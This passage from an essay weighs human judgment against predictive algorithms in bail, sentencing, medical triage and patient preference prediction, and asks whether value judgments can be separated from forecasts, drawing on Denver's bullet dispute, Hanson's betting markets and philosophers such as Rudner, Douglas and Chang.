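Selective labels are a problem here too, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues again relied on the nearly random assignment of cases. If a judge releases almost all defendants who score below some level, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted the judges' release rates for the group against the misconduct rates of the defendants they released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release the whole group. They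 repeated this for different score levels to estimate how the algorithm would do at each release rate.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than a rule that released people at random, but that estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. There is too little data to grade most judges individually.

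The study also estimates that releasing everyone would give a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent, lower than the 15.9 per cent among the defendants the judges released. This suggests that the judges chose badly whom to jail, since the defendants they jailed would have had a lower misconduct rate than those they released. Jail still prevented some misconduct. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with about 15 if everyone had been released.

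The minority of judges who beat the algorithm seem to have known something useful. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants whose files looked similar. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Their judgment thus added something to the algorithm, as doctors' judgment did in the study of gut bleeding.

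All of this assumes that the researchers have specified the judges' objective correctly. Suppose a judge releases a father who is raising two children alone and has a 20 per cent risk of misconduct, and jails a man without children whose risk is 10 per cent. Even if she knows both risks, the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases will be higher than the algorithm's, and the difference will be counted as a lack of skill. Angelova and colleagues accept that in such a case they could say only that she had fallen short of her legal mandate, not that she had mispredicted.

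They looked for signs of such hidden aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar within groups of defendants of similar age, education or race. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges tended to be the fairer ones, so a concern for racial fairness is unlikely to explain the others' poor results. Judges could still have had some unmeasured aim, but it would have to explain a large gap that appears in many kinds of cases.

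The economist Ashesh Rambachan studied bail in New York City and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, as Courthouse News reported. This is lower than the 90 per cent figure but does not contradict it, because it is a minimum and comes from another city.

For bail, then, the evidence about prediction applies to most of the decision because lawmakers have already made most of the value choices. They decided that judges should consider misconduct but not a defendant's children, though they did not set exactly how many people to release. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released between just over 70 per cent and more than 95 per cent of defendants, and a comparison at equal release rates cannot show which rate was right.

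### Youth in Virginia sentencing

Angelova and colleagues say sentencing and college admissions are different, because people making those decisions may pursue several aims at once. In 2002, for example, Virginia courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for drug offences, theft or fraud, if they had no record of violence. The score predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. The state used it to recommend keeping the lowest-risk quarter of offenders out of jail or prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

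Judges did pay attention to the algorithm's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared almost identical offenders just on either side of the cut-off for being recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. The overall incarceration rate did not change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

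Age helps explain why. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raised the score. But courts have traditionally been more lenient with young offenders because they regard them as less to blame. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison. According to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), their sentences were also roughly a quarter shorter.

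Under the bail rule, a defendant's youth can raise both the forecast of reoffending and the threshold for jailing him. Suppose a judge gives a 20-year-old a 0.5 chance of reoffending and a 40-year-old a 0.3 chance. She thinks prison is far more harmful, or far less deserved, at 20, so she sets the threshold at 0.6 for the younger man and 0.25 for the older one. She therefore jails the 40-year-old and releases the 20-year-old. In a replay that measured only reoffending, she would appear to have ranked the two men in the wrong order, even though she accepted both forecasts.

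The scores still led to harsher punishment for young offenders. Compared with older offenders, people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up after Virginia adopted the scores, and their sentences rose by about 12 per cent. Judges' discretion prevented much larger increases, which Stevenson and Doleac estimate would have been 15 percentage points and 53 per cent if judges had followed every recommendation.

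The records don't establish that the judges were right and the algorithm's target too narrow. Judges also gave Black offenders sentences about 12 per cent longer than those of other offenders with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Leniency towards the young and severity towards Black offenders are both systematic departures from the score, so they look alike statistically. People call the first an omitted payoff and the second a bias because of their beliefs about blame and equal treatment, and no data on reoffending could have justified that distinction.

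Following the algorithm would also have had benefits. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Someone has to decide whether the reduction justifies those longer sentences.

The score was also not very accurate. When one person who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, the reoffender had the higher score 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A machine-learning model built for the same study, which used more information, reached only 59.1 per cent. The disappointing result may therefore be due partly to weak prediction, rather than entirely to the judges' other aims.

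Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail young people in bail decisions too. If so, studies like the New York one overestimate judges' errors. The worry is reasonable, since a judge may dislike jailing teenagers whatever the law tells her to consider. But the mid-Atlantic judges did about as badly when the comparison was limited to defendants of similar age, so this reluctance cannot explain much of their result.

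Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the sentences that the guidelines allowed, yet sentences for rape fell after the state introduced it. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them some protection if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime. This fits Albright's explanation for the bail judges and is another reason to doubt that judges who respond to a score have learned something about risk.

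Effects in other places also look small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They found mixed results in studies comparing algorithms with human predictions, and at most modest effects on court decisions. The large gains estimated in the simulations depend on judges following the algorithm, which they often don't do.

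### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Virginia's records did not include a measure of blame. In a well-known medical case, by contrast, hospitals already had data that better measured what they cared about, but the algorithm's developer had chosen to predict something else.

American health systems used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, such as more attention from nurses. It used the predicted cost of each patient's treatment as a stand-in for need. Sick people usually cost more to treat, but those with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people who see doctors often. In the United States, Black patients more often have poor access. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

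Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicted both costs perfectly would rank the first woman higher, although the second may need help more. The error comes from predicting cost instead of need, so better cost predictions would not correct it.

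Obermeyer and colleagues then trained a new model on the same kind of records to predict the number of active chronic illnesses instead of cost. This change raised the share of Black patients from about 14 to about 27 per cent among the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores, whom the hospital would consider first.

This is encouraging for people who want to use algorithms in value-laden decisions. Once the researchers noticed the omitted payoff, they could include much of it, because hospitals record illnesses. They could also show that the old ranking was wrong by the hospitals' own standard, since the programme was meant for patients with the greatest need.

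But the new target also involves assumptions. A count of illnesses treats mild asthma and advanced heart failure as equal unless someone gives them different weights. The sickest patients also may not be the ones an extra nurse would help most. If one patient has six illnesses that no programme can improve and another has three that regular visits would control, the hospital must decide whether need or benefit matters more, and medical records can inform that decision but aren't enough to settle it.

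Human discretion in medicine also has a mixed record. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Jason Abaluck and co-authors of patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. They also cite a study by Amy Finkelstein and co-authors in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people did, perhaps because they knew more. A departure from a guideline may be a mistake, a sign of expertise, or a response to a patient who dislikes the treatment. As with the bail judges, we need to know the aim as well as the outcome to tell which.

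### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics think problems like these are too common to treat one at a time. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and then base a decision about the person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight of them closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they argue that any such system should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows that it avoids seven recurring flaws.

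The mismatch between cost and need is one of their examples. Another flaw is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a useful action, or that the action may change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. (Angelova and colleagues cite a later study in which money bail made no difference to misconduct among released defendants, so this example is disputed.)

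An algorithm may also be used on people unlike those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment was built from cases in about 300 jurisdictions, but in some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A score that indicated high risk in the original data can then lead a court to jail too many people. An algorithm's predictions may also simply be poor. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but a later study measured 0.63.

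The remaining flaws concern how systems treat the people they score. A tool may work worse for some groups than for others. People may have no practical way to challenge a result. A Dutch algorithm wrongly flagged 30,000 parents as having committed welfare fraud, in many cases because of incorrect data, and the government eventually resigned. A score can also reward the wrong behaviour. One proposal would have given kidneys to the patients expected to live longest after a transplant. Because younger patients would have ranked higher, someone with failing kidneys could have improved their rank by letting them fail sooner.

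Wang and colleagues' review shows that the flaws occur in tools that affect many people, and that high accuracy would not fix several of them. They chose the eight systems for their impact, so the review does not show how common the flaws are in general.

People have many of the same flaws as algorithms. Judges also face defendants unlike any they have seen before and find the future hard to predict. Employers who judge applicants by how confident they seem are using a poor stand-in for ability. Virginia's judges treated Black offenders more harshly than other offenders with the same risk score. Stevenson and Doleac argue that an algorithm's racial effects must be weighed against what happens without it. The same is true of its other flaws, so an algorithm's mediocre predictions are no reason to prefer a judge who predicts even worse.

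Defendants may have little chance to contest a decision even when a human judge makes it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, in most cases for less than five minutes.

The reply does not answer every objection. A faulty algorithm can make the same mistake about thousands of people, as the Dutch one did, whereas a careless official affects only the cases she handles. A judge can also notice something important in an unusual case that nobody thought to include in the algorithm, even if she often notices things that don't matter. The people who build a system choose its target once for everyone, so a poor choice is harder to escape than one judge's odd priorities.

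A fairer default would require anyone who defends a way of making decisions, whether human or algorithmic, to show how it compares with the available alternative. Studies of bail come close to doing this for accuracy, since they compare judges and algorithms on an outcome that the law has singled out. For sentencing, a comparison on reoffending alone would favour whichever gave the least weight to other considerations.

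## Whether people can set the values and leave the predictions to algorithms

In bail cases, legislators have chosen most of the outcomes that matter, and judges or algorithms mainly predict them. If other decisions can be divided this way, the evidence about prediction applies to the predictive part, and people keep control of the values. Two psychologists tried to divide a decision this way in the 1970s, during a dispute about police bullets.

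### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974 the Denver police department decided to change its handgun ammunition because the usual round-nosed bullet too often left a wounded person able to shoot back. The chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact, and the department expected them to stop people more effectively and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused far worse injuries. A proposed city law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them.

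Other American cities had the same argument. According to a federal report of the period, *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, opponents said that international rules of war banned the new bullets. Defenders answered that those rules allowed only fully jacketed bullets, so the traditional police bullet broke them too. Some medical examiners saw no difference between the wounds the various bullets caused.

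Denver held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, thought the debate was misdirected because people defended or attacked particular bullets without first saying what a police bullet should do. As a result, politicians and ballistics experts were each making judgments outside their expertise, the politicians about ballistics and the experts about policy.

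Hammond and Adelman separated the two jobs. They first asked the policymakers what mattered to them and found three concerns: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of the three. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight them, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights and combined these with the experts' ratings to give every bullet an overall score.

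The ratings showed that stopping effectiveness and injury did not always rise together, so Denver did not have to trade one against the other. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* explains that stopping someone depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depended on how far the bullet penetrated. The scoring identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began to use it.

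The separation clearly helped, but the case was easier than most. The new bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so anyone who cared about those three things should have preferred it, however they weighted them. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were inferior overall to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have selected one of those eight. The policymakers still disagreed about values, but this now affected only which of the eight they would choose.

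Weighting the three qualities equally was also less neutral than it sounds, because the experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Two thirds of the weight therefore went to what was nearly a single quality. For example, one bullet might score 80 out of 100 for stopping effectiveness and 40 for each kind of safety, while another scores 50 for stopping effectiveness and 60 for each kind of safety. With three equal weights, the averages are 53 and 57, and the second bullet wins. If the two kinds of safety count as one, the averages are 60 and 55 and the first bullet wins, so the choice of what to list matters as much as the choice of weights.

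No algorithm made forecasts in Denver. The case is evidence that people can separate the value judgments in a decision from the predictions, and the studies of prediction would then suggest whether people or algorithms should make the forecasts. Adelman later drew the general lesson that policymakers should be responsible for judgments of value and technical experts for judgments of fact, and that an explicit method should combine the two (summarised in Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). Hammond and two co-authors argued in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* that failing to separate the two kinds of judgment wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

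Some disputes that look like conflicts of values may be mostly about facts. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* covers 15 American gun policies. The experts fell into two camps, one favouring looser laws and the other stricter ones. The camps assessed the policies very differently but appeared to agree on what gun policy should achieve. Better forecasts could reduce such disagreements, though experts may be more likely than the public to share objectives.

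### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes dividing the work of a whole government in this way. Voters would express what they want through elected representatives, who would oversee a measure of national welfare that officials calculate after the fact. Speculators would predict how well a policy would serve that goal by betting on how high the measure would be if the government adopted the policy and how high it would be otherwise. Bets on whichever path the government did not take would be void. If the market expected a score of 102 with a new railway and 100 without it, the government would build the railway.

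Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for adding up values with a system for adding up information, and that he wanted to replace only the second. He thinks speculative markets are much better than democracies at using information. An algorithm that forecast better than the speculators could replace them while voters still set the values.

The scheme turns a question about policy into a narrow prediction task. Officials will eventually publish a welfare figure against which predictions can be checked, whereas nobody can look up whether a railway was a good idea. However, the figure is only as good as the definition of welfare behind it. If the definition leaves out the beauty of a valley, speculators will lose money by caring about it, even if most voters do care. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* would let the measure count certain actions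 as good or bad in themselves, as well as results. A country could, for example, subtract points whenever the police used torture, whatever the torture achieved. Hanson also wants the agencies that measure welfare to be independent and to check one another, because so much would depend on their figures.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb draw the same division inside a firm, between prediction and judgment. They find that better prediction makes it more valuable to work out payoffs, as long as doing so isn't too difficult. A doctor who can't tell which lumps are likely to be cancer may order a biopsy for everyone, and has little reason to work out how bad an unnecessary biopsy is. If a scan shows that some patients have a 2 per cent chance of cancer and others a 60 per cent chance, she has to decide how high the chance must be to justify a biopsy. Better algorithms may therefore leave people with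 more value judgments to make.

### Values inside the forecast

The economist Tyler Cowen said he would bet against Hanson's scheme because he doubted that values and beliefs could be separated so easily. The philosopher of science Richard Rudner had given a reason for this doubt in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that a scientist's job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so the scientist must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

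A bail tool that labels people "dangerous" has this problem because someone had to choose the threshold for the label. The natural reply is that forecasters should report only probabilities and let others decide what to do about them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a version of this reply in 1956. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.3, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

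Rudner's answer is not very convincing. A forecaster who says 0.3 does not have to be sure that 0.3 is right, because the number is a measure of her uncertainty. If 0.3 is her honest estimate, reporting any other number would worsen her expected Brier score, however harmful jail or crime is. Someone's values may determine whether she collects data for another month, and so how precise her estimate is, but they give her no reason to raise or lower it.

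In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas makes a better case by looking at where the data come from. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and kept a fourth group as a control. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Missing too many tumours would make dioxin look safer and lead to weak regulation, while seeing too many would lead to needless regulation. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

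Reporting probabilities would not solve this problem. Given 100 borderline slides, a pathologist who is anxious not to miss a cancer might label 50 as tumours, while a colleague who is anxious to avoid false alarms might label 20. A model trained on the first set of labels will give a typical borderline slide a 0.5 chance of showing a tumour, and a model trained on the second will give it 0.2. Each model's probabilities can be perfectly accurate when tested against labels from the pathologist who trained it. Either number therefore reflects one pathologist's opinion about which mistake is worse, but the regulator who receives it doesn't know that.

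The pathologists could make their choices visible by publishing results under both sets of labels and letting the regulator choose. This works if there are only a few such choices, but twelve choices with two options each would produce 4,096 sets of results. Douglas also points out that scientists often can't say how much difference a choice makes. For example, researchers who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well. Policymakers usually lack the expertise to make the choices, and an ethical overseer who made them would have to follow the research at every stage.

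Douglas holds that values may determine how much evidence we demand before accepting a claim, but that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it. On her view, then, facts are not matters of opinion. She has continued to defend this role for values, most recently in *The importance of values for science* (2023).

How much her argument matters depends on the outcome being predicted. If a court marks defendants as absent when they fail to arrive on the day, lenient and strict people would fill in that record almost identically, so a forecast of missed court dates depends little on anyone's values. They would disagree more about what counts as a tumour, and more still about what counts as child neglect. A model that predicts "neglect" from social workers' reports partly predicts what social workers count as neglect. People can justifiably leave a forecast to an algorithm only when those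 who disagree about values would still record the outcome the same way.

### Options that no single score can rank

Even with perfect facts, the people who set the values might be unable to express them in a form the formula can use. The Denver scores and Hanson's welfare measure both rest on the assumption that one number can represent how good an option is. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good.

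Recall the town that can afford either to open its library on Sundays or to repair a road. Call the library A and the road B, and suppose that the council has thought about it carefully and finds neither better. Somebody then offers to give the library new reading lamps if it opens on Sundays. Call this improved option A+. The council might reasonably hold three views:

- A+ is better than A.
- Neither A nor B is better than the other.
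- A+ is not better than B, because a few lamps don't settle a choice between a library and a road.

No score can fit all three views. If neither A nor B is better, they must have the same score, because unequal scores would make one better than the other. Since A+ is better than A, it must score higher than A, and therefore higher than B, however small the improvement. But that contradicts the third view.

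A sceptic can say that one option is better, or that they are equal, and the council doesn't know which. If you can't tell which of two jars contains more money, you still won't be able to tell after someone drops a penny into one of them. Many hard choices are like this, and research would help with them. Chang replies with a case that is harder to explain by ignorance. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first cup, but still not better than the coffee. She is unlikely to be mistaken about how the drinks taste to her.

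Chang argues that such options can be compared. She asks us to compare Mozart with a terrible sculptor, who is obviously less creative, and then to imagine a series of slightly better sculptors that ends with Michelangelo. She argues that one small improvement can't suddenly make comparison impossible, so we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too. She says that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think that the options are incomparable, or that "better" is too vague to apply. A single score is impossible whether the options are on a par or incomparable, so people who design algorithms don't need to settle which view is right.

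The designers can also do without a single score. The council could instead give a range of weights, and the program could rank one option above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Suppose the library scores 8 for leisure and 2 for safety, the road scores 2 for leisure and 8 for safety, and the lamps raise the library's leisure score to 8.5. The council gives leisure between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, and safety the rest.

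| Option | Score with 40 per cent on leisure | Score with 60 per cent on leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Library (A) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Library with lamps (A+) | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Road (B) | 5.6 | 4.4 |

A+ beats A across the whole range. Between the road and either version of the library, neither option beats the other throughout. The range is therefore consistent with all three of the council's views, which no single score could be.

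Bail judges could use ranges too. A judge might refuse to say exactly how bad a wrongful release is compared with a needless detention, but be sure that it is between one and four times as bad. Under the simple bail rule, her threshold would be between 0.2 and 0.5. A program could recommend release for everyone whose predicted risk is below 0.2 and detention for everyone above 0.5, and leave the rest to her. If the forecasts improved, fewer defendants might fall between the two cutoffs.

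The program then no longer reaches a decision in every case. It also can't safely toss a coin whenever it finds no winner. At one meeting it might swap the library with lamps for the road, since neither is better, and at the next it might swap the road for the library without lamps, for the same reason. The town would end up with a worse library than the one it gave up. A program could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it had already given up, but it still could not determine which of the remaining options the town should want. In later work, Chang suggests that people in this position can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason to choose it. A council that chose the library by committing to be a town that reads would be making such a commitment rather than estimating a weight.

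### Weights that people learn by deciding cases

The council at least knew what it cared about, but people often learn this only by deciding cases, as someone looking for a flat may learn how much she minds noise by standing in a noisy kitchen. If they are asked to state their weights in advance, they may not stand by the numbers they give.

Hammond, Klitz and Cook's *How Systems Analysts Can Provide More Effective Assistance to the Policy Maker* (1977) used the example of American energy policy. Policymakers would judge many possible futures, each with a different mixture of conventional oil and gas, synthetic fuel, imports, nuclear power and coal. An analyst would then express each policymaker's preferences as a weighted sum of these features, much as Goldberg had modelled clinical psychologists. A separate model of the energy system would forecast which futures were achievable. The policymakers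 could look at their weights and change any they didn't like.

Hammond and colleagues also wanted a second set of weights for the methods of reaching each future, such as conservation measures or the timing of price deregulation, because people may care about how a government achieves something as well as what it achieves. However, the three policymakers in their example were imaginary, so the example shows how the method would work but not whether real politicians would find it useful. The researchers admitted that policymakers had mostly ignored such aids.

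People can keep revising their weights after a system is in use. A scholarship panel might first give academic promise three times the weight of hardship. It is then dismayed to see an applicant with average grades, who has brought up two younger brothers, near the bottom of the list. The panel could double the weight on hardship, see how the whole list changes, and decide whether it prefers the new order. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment between principles and cases "reflective equilibrium".

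Explicit weights can be useful even to people who distrust them. In 1970 Dawes proposed that a committee at the University of Oregon use a points system to decide which departments would lose fellowships. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition. The departments could then see the reasons for the cuts and argue about them, although the points did not prove that the cuts were right.

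Revision has limits, though. If a program handles every application, the panel will never meet the applicant with two brothers and will have no reason to change its mind. So somebody must keep reading a sample of the cases, including some that the program rejected. Applicants whom the panel turned down under the old weights may also ask why they should suffer for what it hadn't yet learned. And a case may reveal a factor that new weights can't account for because nobody recorded it. The panel can add a question about caring for relatives to next year's form, but only after noticing that such care matters.

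The weighted sum may be too simple. Hardship may matter a great deal when an applicant's grades are good and hardly at all when she is likely to fail the course. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in more than a million ways, and no panel can decide in advance how to judge them all. A panel that uses a sum with twenty weights avoids that work by assuming that each fact counts the same regardless of the others.

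The panel can check whether its revisions are producing a stable rule without knowing which decisions are correct. If it changes the weights often in the first year and rarely in the third, it has probably found a rule that it accepts. If it still changes them for every tenth applicant, it is deciding case by case and adjusting the formula to fit its latest decision.

### Where the division works

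Choosing a site for an ambulance station can be divided well into a prediction and a value judgment. An algorithm can forecast how quickly ambulances would reach each district, and recorded response times will later show whether it was right, whatever anyone thinks about fairness between town and country. The council, if residents accept that the choice belongs to it, can decide how much a minute saved in a remote village is worth compared with a minute saved for many more people in the town. It can give a range if it can't settle on a figure, and revise its answer after seeing the results on a map. Bail is similar where the law limits judges to considering a few recorded outcomes. For decisions like these, the evidence that algorithms predict better is a good reason to let them make the forecasts, though not to let them decide how much each outcome matters.

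Other decisions can be only partly separated into values and predictions. A parole board can use an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, but not to decide whether the prisoner has been punished enough. In child protection, an algorithm might predict hospital visits quite well, but predictions of neglect would depend on someone's view of what good parents do.

A town choosing a war memorial can leave even less to an algorithm. The algorithm could forecast the cost of each design, how long the stone would last and perhaps how many people would visit. The committee would still have to work out what the town wants to say about its dead, and the members may not know that until they have argued over the designs.

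## Studies that predict what a person or public would choose

In Denver, policymakers made the value judgments and left the ratings to experts. Other researchers have used algorithms to predict the value judgments themselves. They predict what a person or a whole public would choose, then check the predictions against people's recorded choices. If this works, the evidence that algorithms predict better than people might apply to values as well as to facts.

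### Relatives who choose for a patient

Suppose an 80-year-old woman is in a coma after a stroke, and her doctors must decide whether to try to revive her if her heart stops. She left no instructions. In most American states, the doctors would turn to a relative, known as a surrogate, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, called substituted judgment, into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the doctors ought to follow the answer. If a hospital accepts the moral claim, much of the decision depends on predicting what the patient would have chosen.

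Relatives and other surrogates correctly predict whether a patient would want a treatment 68 per cent of the time, according to a 2006 review of 16 studies and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who conducted the review, describe it in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The studies asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and separately asked each surrogate to guess the answers. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those whom the law assigned, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

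The review also found that talking about treatment beforehand did not make the guesses more accurate. That result is less certain, because two studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, linked such conversations to better guesses. The median accuracy in the 2024 review was 71 per cent.

How impressive these figures are depends on how much patients differ from one another. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, which seems too harsh if chance means tossing a coin. But when nearly everyone wants the same thing, beating a coin toss is easy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the answers correctly. But 97.5 per cent of the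 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that was almost as simple. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. They based the rule on surveys of the American public and gave it no facts about the individual. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent, so knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no advantage over knowing what most Americans want. These scenarios were probably easier than most, and many described the outlook only in words, so the researchers had to classify each description as hopeful or bleak.

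### Algorithms that predict a patient's wishes

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then relate these characteristics to the choices. For the woman in the coma, it might estimate an 80 per cent chance that she would refuse resuscitation.

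Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest using a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of writing. Developers would fine-tune the model, or train it further, on text by or about one patient. They might use her emails, medical records and questionnaire answers, or her choices in a game that made her trade a longer life against independence. They could give the medical material more influence by training the model on it more times. If she had left too little material, they could add her relatives' accounts of her. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want the decision to be made, and how strongly she would feel about each.

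Nobody can check a prediction about an unconscious patient against what she wants at the time. If she dies, nobody can ask her, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend using the same standard as the surrogate studies, which is what competent people say they would want in imagined situations. Where possible, researchers would also question people shortly before they lost capacity and again after they recovered. The accuracy figures so far measure how well a method predicts people's answers to hypothetical questions.

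*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first predictor built with machine learning. It used a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The best model was correct for 70.6 per cent of people who were not in its training data. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. That comparison is more informative than comparing 70.6 per cent with the older figure of 68, because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question.

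The predictor was not a fine-tuned language model of the kind that Earp and colleagues want, and there is less evidence for those. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time, but gives no figure for relatives. The team now describes the program as a "co-pilot" that shows patients which of their values support each option and where those values conflict. This use would help people make decisions while they are still able to.

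### Objections to predicting a patient's choice

Even if a model correctly predicts what the woman in the coma would choose, she has not made the choice herself. Some critics argue that respecting her autonomy, her right to run her own life, means deciding for the reasons she would have had. Suppose she would refuse resuscitation because of her faith. A model could correctly predict her refusal from her age, 80, and her university education, but she would consider those facts irrelevant.

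The personalised version is partly a reply to this objection, since it would draw on the patient's own words. Earp and colleagues imagine a program that cites a patient's old email. After hearing that a friend's father could no longer communicate, the patient had written that he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could then judge how much the email should count. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the family could read such an email without the program, and that if nothing relevant exists, the program may produce something plausible but misleading.

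The dilemma leaves out the cases in between. A patient may have written 5,000 messages, many of which bear slightly on the question but none of which settles it. Research on hiring suggests that people are good at gathering information but bad at combining it, so a program might help most in these cases, though nobody has yet shown that it would. A daughter's guess is not her mother's decision either, so the original objection also applies to relatives.

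Some patients care more about who decides than about which treatment they get. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults would rather leave medical decisions to their family than decide alone. If a hospital overruled such a patient's daughter because a program predicted the patient's treatment choice more accurately, it would ignore what the patient wanted. Earp and colleagues answer that their model would also predict who a patient wants to decide. That is a fair reply, but the higher the probability the model assigns to the patient wanting her daughter to decide, the less reason the hospital has to follow its prediction about treatment.

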